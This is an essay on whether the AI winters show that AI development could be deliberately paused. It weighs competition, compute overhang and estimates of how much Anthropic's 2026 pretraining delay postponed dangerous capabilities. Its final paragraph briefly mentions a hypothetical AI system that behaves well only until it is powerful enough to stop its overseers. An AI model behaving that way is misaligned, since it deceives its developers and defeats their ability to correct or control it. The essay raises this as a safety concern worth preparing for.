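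The evidence strongly suggests that progress in chips and the supply of photographs did not depend on AI budgets. In the toy model of the delay reading, a fifth of the progress in computing depends on demand from AI researchers. The true share before 2012 was probably close to zero, although AI has since become a major reason for building chips. Labels and trained people did depend on AI budgets, but they were also the cheapest inputs. A few million dollars a year, spread over several countries, was enough to keep them available, so it was unlikely that every source would disappear at once.

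The claim that compute and data would have grown whatever people chose is much weaker. The Pentagon chose to buy integrated circuits when they cost $50 each, and courts and legislatures mostly let researchers copy photographs without asking the people who took them. A different copyright rule is perhaps the most realistic way a single decision could have delayed ImageNet. This history doesn't support Kurzweil's confidence that nothing affects the growth of computing, because that growth depended on people continuing to buy computers.

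Most of these decisions had nothing to do with AI. Cutting AI grants in 1995 would have done very little to prevent deep learning. Slowing the supply of computing power would have meant interfering with video games, office computers or the web, and hardly anyone would have agreed to that to stop a technology that most experts thought had failed.

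## What the winters imply about stopping AI deliberately

The AI winters are good evidence that people can slow AI research, but poor evidence either that a society could stop it everywhere or that a deliberate halt would have to fail. Funders in the winters gave up on something that seemed not to work, whereas a deliberate halt would require giving up something that does work and enforcing that decision.

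### Two opposite lessons

Morrison's argument in UnHerd goes from the funding collapses to the claim that society can set AI aside. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. In the winters, funders withdrew their support from AI.
2. AI research stopped as a result.
3. A society can do on purpose what those funders did without a plan.
4. Nothing has happened since to make this harder.

*Conclusion:* society can stop AI.

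The recoveries suggest the opposite lesson:

1. Every AI winter ended.
2. Each ended because computing power and data kept growing until somebody found AI worth another try.
3. A deliberate halt would leave that growth alone.

*Conclusion:* any halt will end.

The first premise of each is true, or nearly so. The trouble is in the rest.

### From a funding collapse to a halt

Research continued through every winter because the cuts fell only on particular agencies' contracts and particular laboratories. While American researchers were abandoning neural networks, Fukushima was building them in Japan and Ivakhnenko in Kyiv, and nobody had tried to stop them. The Science Research Council may have wanted a reason to cut off one laboratory in Edinburgh, but it was not trying to stop research in other countries.

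The first lesson is partly right, since the cuts did slow progress. If neglect delayed image recognition by three to ten years, then a few uncoordinated decisions by funders had a large effect, and a coordinated effort could presumably have a larger one.

The third premise is harder to judge, because a planned halt would be stronger than a winter in some ways and weaker in others. A law can restrict private funding, which a research council cannot, and it can stay in force after the research starts to go well. But a ban would need enforcement, which a winter does not. Researchers who lost their grants in the winters were free to carry on, and their former funders didn't care if they did. Under a ban, someone would have to look for the people who carried on, and they would have a reason to hide.

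During the AI winters, much AI work continued under other names. People could easily evade a ban on "AI" in the same way. A rule based on something measurable, such as training compute, would be harder to evade by renaming.

### When competition takes away the choice

The fourth premise fails because AI has become useful. Allan Dafoe, who heads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a theory of why that matters, which he explained in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Historians who reject technological determinism like to say that a technology only opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He argues that any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

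On this account, a technology seems to drive itself only when it gives its users a real advantage and rivals are close enough to use that advantage against anyone who holds out.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought gunmaking under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. The country kept largely to itself for about two centuries. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and roughly fifteen years of upheaval ended with a government determined to modernise. Some lords kept guns and gunsmiths throughout, so Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan lost the technology, but that doesn't affect his main point that the policy lasted until a stronger power chose to challenge it. Until then, the sea protected Japan enough to keep the policy in place. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, remarks that a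 people on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom to fall behind.

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* offers some wider support for the mechanism. It argues that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. But it studies adoption, mostly of technology invented abroad, so it is weaker evidence on whether states would keep funding invention.

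A cruder version of the idea has no conditions. According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines were so great a prize that people would stop at nothing to build them first. The second winter counts against Vinge's version, because American officials cut their programme despite their fear of Japan. It is consistent with Dafoe's, because an expert system that failed outside its speciality gave Japan no advantage, so the United States could drop the subject without falling behind.

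The conditions Dafoe describes were therefore absent during the winters, so the winters aren't evidence of how people behave under them. Today, companies that refrain from developing AI give up revenue, and states that refrain risk falling behind their rivals.

Dafoe works for one of the competitors, and the belief that competition leaves no choice is convenient for a company in a race. But he developed the theory in his doctoral research, years before he joined. He also accepts that military competition has declined in modern times. His theory allows for a halt, because competition only compels people who can't agree to restrain themselves. He thinks countries able to coordinate globally could limit AI to uses they judged safe.

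He also suggests a reason why scholars disagree so much over inevitability. Those who study technology up close, through interviews and archives, tend to find choices and accidents, while those who study long trends tend to find necessity. He compares the first group to people who explain waves by wind and thrown stones and dismiss someone who has noticed that the water rises with the moon. The literature on neural networks follows the same pattern. Olazaran works from interviews and Kurzweil from the falling price of computing, and each may be right about the scale he studies.

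### Does every halt end?

Past recoveries are too few to support a claim about all halts. Suppose that the five declines in the chronology of AI winters count as five separate cases, and that all of them ended. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short run of results, adds one to the successes and two to the total:

*(5 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 6/7, or 86%*

Even a generous reading of the five cases leaves a one-in-seven chance that the next decline would not end. That reading is too generous, because the cases overlap in time and people only call a decline a winter if a recovery follows.

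More importantly, nobody was trying to prevent these recoveries. No official objected when the System Development Foundation funded Rumelhart's group or when the Canadian institute funded Hinton's. Anyone with a little money and an unfashionable belief in neural networks could fund the research that would end a winter, as a few people did.

A ban on AI might be much harder to end than a winter. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in 2023, points out that repealing a rule is usually harder than passing it. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has lost money and influence. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA. The following year, a conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some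 of these have since loosened, but the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. But the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. Millions of people wanted to drink and knew what they were missing, which may be closer to the position of people who already use AI every day.

The third premise of the second lesson depends on a halt leaving computing power alone. In the past no one had any reason to interfere with it, but a deliberate halt could include limits on chips. Without them, the halt would become harder to enforce over time. Dafoe argues that once computing gets cheap enough, any doctoral student can try an idea, so somebody is likely to find whatever that computing makes possible. Suppose that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years. A training run that costs $100 million when a ban begins would cost about $3 million after ten years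 and $100,000 after twenty. An inspector might have to watch a dozen companies at first, but after twenty years would have to watch anyone who could spend $100,000.

### AI now pays for its own chips

That calculation assumes that chips would keep improving during a halt, which was a safe assumption in 1975 or 1995 but is much less safe now. Nvidia's revenue has come to depend mostly on AI. In the year to January 2016, chips for data centres brought in 7% of the company's revenue, and video games more than half. In the year to January 2025, data centres brought in 88%, or $115 billion, and games about 9%. These are one firm's sales and not every data centre chip runs AI, but Nvidia is the leading supplier and AI accounts for nearly all of the growth. AI Impacts notes that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, have no market outside AI.

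A collapse in AI investment would therefore leave less money for designing the next chips and building the factories to make them. The AI Now Institute argues that confident talk about AGI sustains this funding. If so, the supply of computing power now depends partly on investors' expectations of AI, which collapsed in the winters.

A rough calculation shows what might happen if investment merely stopped growing. From 2012 to 2022, training compute doubled four times every two years. If better chips accounted for one of those doublings, larger budgets accounted for the other three. At the rate Hernandez and Brown measured, better methods added the equivalent of about 1.6 more doublings every two years.

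| Doublings in two years | Larger budgets | Better chips | Better methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past pace | 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Budgets stop growing | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Budgets stop growing and chips improve half as fast | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Such a stall would slow progress to between a third and a half of its old pace. This estimate assumes a rate of improvement for chips and takes its figures for methods from image recognition. Methods would probably also improve more slowly, because researchers find many of their ideas by running large experiments, but progress would still continue.

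An outright collapse would do more damage than a stall, and more than the earlier winters did, because those left the supply of chips almost untouched. In the toy model, a fifteen-year winter can move the final date because computing depends on AI.

### Does a pause only store up faster progress?

A common argument against pausing AI is that the delayed progress would come rapidly once the pause ended. AI Impacts illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities, followed by a complete repeal. Chips keep improving during the ban, creating an "overhang" of unused computing power. When the ban ends, companies can immediately train much larger systems than before, and capabilities jump back towards their old trend. Such a jump might be more dangerous than steady growth, because safety researchers would have had less time to study the most capable systems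 and society would have to adjust to several years of change in a few months.

Something like this did happen to neural networks, which had plenty of unused computing power to draw on after 2012. But their earlier decline differs from a ban on a quickly improving technology, because it came from disappointment and fashion, and because the networks had never worked well enough before then to establish a trend.

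AI Impacts looked for closer parallels in other technologies. It examined several hundred graphs of progress from a database with 135 entries and from 21 of its own case studies. It was looking for a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then a burst of growth made possible by better inputs. It reported that it did not find this pattern.

The land speed record came closest to an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could seldom get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years without quite reaching the old trend before progress paused again. The record had no economic or military importance, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered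 more, someone would probably have obtained a jet engine sooner.

A graph of the capacity of optical cables has almost exactly the predicted shape, even though no outside event delayed the technology. The next generation of cables needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement than usual.

This search is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than the number of graphs implies. War or regulation rarely halts a technology that people badly want, so most of the graphs could not have shown an overhang. AI Impacts does not count how many had a suitable pause. Whole economies have shown such catch-up growth. As Dafoe mentions, Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths within about a decade of 1945. They still had people who knew how to run factories, and an AI industry would similarly still have skilled people after a short pause.

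AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare partly because money and talent leave the field. Investors can return quickly, but people who have retrained or chosen other careers take longer. The neural network revival of the 1980s doesn't fit this very well, because newcomers arrive fast when a method works, even if they take a while to become good at it.

One reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, so they have nothing to store up. AI might be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is the best reason to think AI could be an exception. How strong it is depends on how much chip makers rely on AI. If the compute that a dollar buys normally doubles every two years, then after a five-year ban a dollar would buy:

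- 5.7 times as much compute if chip progress doesn't depend on AI at all
- 2.4 times as much if half of it does
- 1.2 times as much if nine-tenths of it does.

Training compute would have grown about a thousandfold in those five years at its 2012 to 2022 pace. So even in the first case, companies would have to multiply their budgets by about 180 to return to that trend. Cheaper chips alone would not create a large overhang, though one is possible if investors rush back.

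If a pause stopped companies from training new systems but let them keep selling old ones, they would still have revenue and buy chips. Such a pause would probably leave a bigger overhang than a total ban.

### The six-week delay of 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from the announcement that gives the dates as November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails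 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

The delay was not a winter, because Anthropic had money and believed in its product but chose to wait anyway. It is a better example of deliberate restraint than anything in the 1970s or 1980s, though a very small one. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just reached a natural break between models. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence.

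*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that forecasts the development of AI. In the group's model, delaying the start of one Anthropic pretraining run by at least 42 days postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 5% to 7% of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and use the improvements when pretraining begins.

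Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the wait, proposes a law that would make companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person.

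| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
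| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model. The effect is still small because researchers can use the previous, only slightly worse model in the meantime. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The group welcomes these measures but wants a much longer pause, which gives it some reason to find small ones inadequate.

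### One company's delay and a general one

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's two or three days, since Amodei is measuring Anthropic's position relative to its rivals and Lifland is measuring when the world gets dangerous AI. A company can give up much of its lead and barely change that date, because its rivals keep going.

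That is also the usual argument against stopping alone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates it with hypothetical numbers. If a company thinks there is an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does, it should expect dropping out to make the world less safe. The reasoning is valid, but several companies can believe this about themselves at once, and then all of them race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes the same pressure on companies and countries. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing all frontier AI development.

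If all the leading American companies slowed down together, none of them would lose its place to another. Their followers would probably slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have worse American methods and models to steal, and weaker American models whose outputs they could use to train their own (distillation). This weakens the claim that someone will always carry on at full speed, because some of those who would carry on depend on those who would stop.

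Rivalry would still make a deliberate stop difficult. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is six to twelve months at most. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. They disagree about what China would do, and the winters are no guide to that because no government in 1974 or 1988 had to trust a rival to stop.

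### What a delay is worth if the outcome stays the same

If the winters only postponed AI, a deliberate slowdown would only postpone it too. People sometimes treat this as a reason not to bother, but the AI Futures Project accepts it and still wants a delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but wants them to delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready.

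The date matters because other things also change with time. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which people could have invented before the car but didn't, so early motorists went without one for decades. A slowdown in AI capabilities is useful if safety work continues at its normal speed, because each new capability then arrives in a better-prepared world. According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei argued earlier in 2026 that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. They reply that his proposed 60-day wait would add about a third of a year.

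The past AI winters slowed work on neural networks, but hardly anyone used the time to prepare for networks that worked, because hardly anyone expected them to work. People who delay AI deliberately would at least start out knowing what they want the time for.

Postponing AI also postpones its benefits. Amodei entered the field hoping it would lead to better treatments for major diseases, and with a delay, some people who are ill now would die before those treatments arrived. The extra time could also be wasted. Dafoe points out that companies already have to make their products fairly safe to sell them, so some safety research would happen anyway, perhaps a couple of years later. He thinks the extra time is best spent on problems that customers would not notice until too late, such as a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop.
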